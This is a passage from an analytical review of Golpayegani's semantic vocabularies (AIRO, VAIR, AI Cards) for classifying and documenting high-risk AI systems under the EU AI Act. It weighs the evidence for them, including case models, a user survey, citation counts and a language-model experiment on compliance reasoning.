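Anyone who records a capability as "profiling" has already made most of the legal judgement that point 6(e) requires. In the 2023 example, the capability is "behaviour analysis", which doesn't count as profiling in the table above. But EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their behaviour. A lawyer could reasonably record this capability as profiling and the purpose as investigating offences. The same system would then match point 6(e).

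Golpayegani makes a similar judgement about VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. She places it under point 6(a), on the risk of becoming a victim of crime, which seems clear. She adds that it could also fall under point 5(a), on eligibility for essential public assistance, if police protection is a form of assistance. Whether it is remains arguable, and a rule-checker can't settle that question.

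Golpayegani and her co-authors don't claim that software can classify systems by itself, which this objection would refute. In the 2025 paper they say that some of their concepts need legal interpretation, and they present the framework as support for legal experts rather than a replacement. For Golpayegani, the main advantage of coded rules is that other people can inspect, compare and change the interpretations in them. Two lawyers who disagree about behaviour analysis can trace their disagreement to a single term. If a court later decides the point, someone can change the rule once and recheck every stored description instead of rereading legal memos.

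This is a good answer, but it depends on what people record. Five choices from a list show what someone decided but not why, so a provider would be wise to attach its reasons. Golpayegani and colleagues also suggest that large language models could help label many AI uses, with safeguards against invented answers. That would save time, but the model would be making the legal judgement, and a person would still have to check it.

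### The Commission's draft guidelines

Providers will soon have an official interpretation to compare with Golpayegani's. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that national authorities are likely to follow them.

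The draft guidelines partly fit the five concepts. They make providers responsible for stating a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, and answering Golpayegani's five questions is a good way to start writing one. But the guidelines also deal with human involvement, complex or agentic systems and the Article 6(3) exceptions, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the five concepts cover none of these directly. AIRO already has terms for human involvement and level of automation, so Golpayegani could add conditions that use them.

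The Commission's examples would also make a much better test than two synthetic descriptions per rule, because Golpayegani didn't choose them and they come with official answers. In a fair test, people who don't know those answers would describe each system in VAIR's terms before the software checks it. Researchers could then trace any disagreement with the official answers to either a faulty rule or the words people chose.

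## What evidence is there that the approach works in practice?

No provider can yet show that a knowledge graph helped it meet the AI Act's high-risk rules, because those rules don't apply until December 2027. The evidence so far is indirect. Golpayegani and her colleagues have checked the ontologies with software, modelled a few AI systems, surveyed people about a documentation format and counted the works that reuse their research. Other researchers have tried AIRO with language models.

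### Technical checks

Golpayegani started from a list of questions that her vocabularies had to cover, such as "In which domain is the AI system used?" The questions were about identifying high-risk systems, describing intended purposes, documenting risks and registering systems. She then checked that each question had a matching concept and relation. AIRO and VAIR covered most of the questions, and AIUP and AICat supplied the extra terms for use policies and registration. The check shows that the vocabularies cover her questions, but she wrote the questions herself, so it can't show that they are the ones a provider or an authority will ask.

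Golpayegani also ran two reasoners, programs that work out what an ontology's definitions imply, to look for contradictions. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a reasoner can find a contradiction only where the ontology rules something out, and AIRO rules out little. For example, it doesn't restrict what kind of thing can have a risk, and it doesn't make some of its classes mutually exclusive. A program that scans ontologies for common errors flagged both points, but she left them unchanged to keep AIRO flexible. As a result, software will catch fewer mistakes in a provider's description.

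Both vocabularies got full marks from FOOPS!, a tool that scores ontologies on how easily others can find, access, combine and reuse them. This is a good sign that they are properly published, with a permanent address and an open licence. The score doesn't measure whether two companies would describe the same system in the same way.

None of these programs can check the legal content, so Golpayegani consulted experts at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, mainly about the Act's documentation rules. The experts gave personal opinions, not the Commission's position.

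### Uber's driver check and VioGén

Besides the invented exam monitor Proctify, Golpayegani and colleagues modelled two real systems from the AIAAIC repository. They looked for systems that were probably high-risk, came from different fields and had detailed documentation.

Uber's Real-Time ID Check uses facial recognition to confirm that the person using a driver's account is the registered driver. Drivers it failed to recognise twice in a row lost their contracts and licences. Many of the reported failures involved drivers from ethnic minorities or vulnerable groups. The researchers place the system under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers decisions about working relationships.

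VioGén, the Spanish police system, calculates its risk score from a questionnaire that victims of gender violence answer when they file a report. Ambiguous questions or bad timing could distort the score, and a victim with too low a score might not get protection. Officers could raise the score, but they mostly trusted it even when there were warning signs, according to a 2022 external audit that the researchers cite.

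In AIRO's terms, the ambiguous questions are a risk source and the officers' power to raise the score is a control. An auditor searching the graph for risks without a control would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the control often failed in practice.

The models show that AIRO can describe quite different systems, including ones its developers didn't invent. But the researchers worked from failures that were already public, so they couldn't test whether AIRO would have helped Uber or the Spanish police record the risks beforehand. They also did the modelling themselves. A better test of interoperability would be to have two outside teams describe VioGén separately and then compare their graphs. Golpayegani and colleagues say they wanted to show that the vocabularies could be applied, not that they were complete, and they list the small number of examples as a limitation.

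### The AI Cards survey

Few people will want to read a knowledge graph directly, so Golpayegani also designed a one-page summary, the AI Card, with Isabelle Hupont, Cecilia Panigutti and Sven Schade of the Joint Research Centre and with Pandit, O'Sullivan and Lewis. *AI Cards* (2024) presents the design. Software can generate the card from the graph with SPARQL queries.

The card has nine sections. On Proctify's card, a university could see which components the system uses, whether students know that AI is monitoring them and whether they can challenge an alarm. The risk section summarises the likelihood, severity and remaining level of risks to health and safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment. It also shows the types of control the provider has applied. A radar chart shows qualities such as accuracy and robustness.

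Golpayegani surveyed 50 people about the card:

- 23 students on a data governance course at Dublin City University, some of whom also had notable jobs in public bodies, companies or NGOs
- 18 academics, whom she reached through her own research centre
- 9 people from industry, policy and standards, who answered an open call

Of these respondents, 86% found the human-readable card useful or very useful for presenting key information. Most also thought the machine-readable version would be at least somewhat useful, especially for establishing a common language about AI and its risks. These opinions are encouraging, but respondents only looked at the card and an example. Nobody had to use the card to find an error or compare it with ordinary documentation. One respondent, who wasn't familiar with the Act's details, chose a middle score because there was no "I don't know" option.

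The survey also included an adapted System Usability Scale, which turns ten ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The mean was 62.95 and the median 61.25. Golpayegani calls this fairly good, but "slightly below average" would be more accurate, since a commonly quoted average for the scale is about 68. The comparison is loose because the scale was made for interactive products and the AI Card is a static page.

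In individual ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, respondents tended to agree that people would like to use the cards frequently (3.9) and to disagree that the cards were inconsistent (2.04). But they also leaned towards agreeing that users would need a technical person's support (3.46) and that they would have to learn a lot first themselves (3.2). The need for support and learning matters for small companies, which have the most to gain from easier compliance and are the least likely to have a Semantic Web specialist. Golpayegani suggests that an interactive interface would help.

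Some of the written comments were more critical than the scores. One respondent noted that the card doesn't show whether a provider's measures are effective. Another pointed out that developers could easily hide something if nobody audited their claims. A third worried that users might have to query every system differently, because the example graph used names its provider had made up. Proctify's graph takes "student" and "education" from VAIR, but uses its own name for the risk to darker-skinned students. An authority searching for the same risk across several companies would have to match such names first, or search by something the graphs share, such as the right affected.

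Golpayegani used the comments to improve the card. For example, she changed "rights" to "fundamental rights" and added the source of the data and the system's number in the EU database.

Golpayegani did not assess how easily people can fill in a card, because she expects software to generate it. But software can only generate a card from an existing graph, and someone has to enter the system's purposes, risks and controls into that graph. Entering this information is probably most of the work, and the survey didn't measure it.

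### Citations and reuse

By July 2026, 63 works had cited the original AIRO paper and 58 had cited the paper that introduced VAIR. Golpayegani and colleagues give the total as 121 studies, but ten works cite both papers, so there are 111 different works. In August 2024, Golpayegani knew of 25 citations to her five main thesis papers combined. She compiled the 2024 and 2026 counts differently, but interest has clearly grown.

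The researchers read these works and recorded why each one cited them. A work can have more than one reason.

| Reason for the citation | AIRO paper | VAIR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | 9 | 21 |
| Related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reuse of the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |
| Reuse of the ontologies | 22 | 8 |
| Adoption of the development method | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation of the contributions | 0 | 2 |
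| Planned future use | 3 | 1 |

Twenty-two cases of reuse is a good result for a specialised ontology. They include IBM's risk tools, a quality management method for medical AI, and an ontology for applied ethics. Other researchers have used VAIR to label reports of flaws in AI systems. These projects show that people outside the original team can understand the vocabularies and find them worth building on.

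However, the researchers define reuse broadly enough to include works that only consulted the vocabularies as lists of concepts, without loading them into software. The count leaves out Golpayegani's own citations but includes some by her co-authors, such as Rintamaki and Pandit's ontology for fundamental rights impact assessments. That ontology and the Eticas taxonomy are the only two works found to reuse AIRO through DPV. Integration into DPV was supposed to encourage reuse but has had little effect so far.

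The largest group of connected papers comes from Nokia Bell Labs and mostly reuses the five-concept structure. In one project, researchers used a language model to generate possible uses of a technology, described each one with the five concepts, and then assessed its risk category under the Act. They used the same structure for mobile and wearable devices, a visual atlas of AI incidents and an impact assessment report. In another paper, researchers from the lab included definitions from AIRO and VAIR in prompts for a language model that analysed harms.

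Golpayegani and colleagues treat Nokia's work and IBM's as a sign that their vocabularies can be used in practice. That is fair, but both projects come from research groups, and neither shows a provider preparing its documentation for an authority. The five concepts also work well as five boxes on a form, so Nokia's papers are better evidence for Golpayegani's analysis of Annex III than for knowledge graphs.

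Only two of the citing works evaluate the contributions. Bogucka and colleagues, from Nokia, consulted AI practitioners and compliance experts in 2024 while designing and testing their impact assessment report, which uses the five concepts to describe a system. They tested whether the report suited its users, not whether the concepts lead to correct legal classifications. In 2025, Sooklall and Fonou-Dombeu included VAIR in a study of an algorithm that ranks ontologies on several criteria. Such a ranking may help someone choose an ontology, but it doesn't test whether VAIR makes compliance easier.

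### A test with language models

Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) come closer to a practical test in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, an experiment on whether knowledge graphs help language models answer questions about AI rules. Five models built graphs from the AI Act, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a list of security risks from the software security organisation OWASP. Each model built one graph with a simplified version of AIRO and another with categories it chose itself.

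The models then answered 42 questions, which ranged from looking up a definition to deciding whether a piece of code complied with a rule. They answered each question five times with each graph and five times without any documents. Another language model scored their answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the researchers' own.

| Model | No graph | AIRO-based graph | Graph with the model's own categories |
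|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 4.38 | 4.56 | 4.68 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 3.90 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 3.79 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| nemotron:30b | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.45 |
| granite4:micro | 3.29 | 3.56 | 3.48 |

Every model scored higher with a graph. But the models given a graph also received passages from the original documents, while those without one received only the question and some worked examples, so the passages alone might explain the improvement. The largest and most consistent gains were on looking up definitions and details, as one would expect from giving a model the text. To measure the effect of the graph itself, the researchers would also have to test the models with the same passages but no graph.

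The comparison between the two graphs is fairer, because the models received original text in both cases, but it gives little support to AIRO. Three of the five models did better with their own categories and the other two did better with AIRO, all by small margins.

Baldwin and Ghanavati tested only a reduced version of the ontology, though. They started from the 2022 version and kept seven kinds of thing and six relations. They merged impacts into consequences, which removed the distinction Golpayegani had introduced to keep harm to people visible. They also note that a formal ontology may have advantages, such as interoperability, that their test didn't capture.

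One failure bears directly on interoperability. When the researchers asked what all three documents require for unbiased training data, the AIRO-based answer missed the relevant OWASP entry, which concerns data "poisoning". The software searched for similar wording, and "poisoning" has little in common with "bias". Sharing AIRO's general categories didn't solve this, and someone would still have had to link the two terms.

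Baldwin and Ghanavati acknowledge that 42 questions is a small set and that no developers took part. None of the five models is among the strongest now available, so the gains may be different today. Above all, the graphs describe policies, whereas Golpayegani mainly wants providers to describe their systems. Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026) also focus on rules rather than systems in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, where they use language models and knowledge graphs to extract obligations from the Act.

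Baldwin and Ghanavati cite a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues in which language models with knowledge graphs outperformed text-only systems on compliance tasks. This result is more favourable to knowledge graphs in general, but the system with knowledge graphs structured regulations in its own way.

### Keeping up with the law

That AIRO can adapt to changes in the Act and in standards is one of the better-supported claims. Its concepts and relations changed very little over the Act's seven versions, and most of the changes were to definitions taken from Article 3. When ISO replaced its risk vocabulary in 2022, Golpayegani and colleagues only had to update the references, and the 2023 AI risk management standard required no changes.

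This stability comes partly from AIRO's generality, since most of the updating falls on VAIR and the classification rules. The researchers recorded their changes on GitHub but didn't publish a separate release for each version of the Act, so outsiders can't easily tell how much work the updates took.

The amendments of July 2026 are a useful test, because lawmakers made them after the first stable release. Besides the delays and new prohibitions, they broaden the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AIRO's core can probably stay as it is, but the classification rules need additions and VAIR may need new terms. In their 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues mention the amendments but describe no update in response, and their list of versions ends with the 2024 text.

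DPV's module for the Act has the same problem in version 2.3, which Golpayegani and other members of the community group published in February 2026 as *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*. It predates the amendments and still contains the old definition of "safety component", which lawmakers have since narrowed. A company using that definition might wrongly conclude that a convenience feature was a safety component. The module also leaves the criteria for high-risk and prohibited systems, and a specification for technical documentation, to future work. In its *Changelog for DPV 2.3*, the W3C DPVCG tentatively scheduled the next version for July 2026, the month the amendments entered into force.

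### Real cases and measured savings

Golpayegani concedes that she has tested her tools on only a few examples, but replies that real cases of compliance with the Act don't exist yet and may not for several years. This defence is reasonable, and the delay to the high-risk rules has strengthened it. Her later work doesn't fill the gap. *Semantic Frameworks to Support Implementation of the EU AI Act*, a 2026 journal paper she wrote with three co-authors, again supports the classification rules, AIUP, the SPARQL queries and AICat with proof-of-concept implementations.

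A student project on offer at her university, Trinity College Dublin, could add more cases. *EU AI Act's High-Risk & Prohibited AI Use Cases* would turn the examples in two sets of EU guidelines into a searchable knowledge graph. This would produce a much larger collection, but it would not in itself test her existing frameworks, because the project would use them to label the examples.

Golpayegani writes that her approach "reduces the resources required" to manage information about AI systems, and that providers and deployers could lower their compliance costs. None of these studies measures either saving, or whether people make fewer mistakes with a knowledge graph than with ordinary documents. Researchers could find out without waiting for real cases, by using an invented system such as Proctify. They could hide the same errors in a graph and in ordinary documents, give each version to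 a different group of auditors, and compare how many errors each group finds and how long it takes. They would also have to count the hours spent building the graph.
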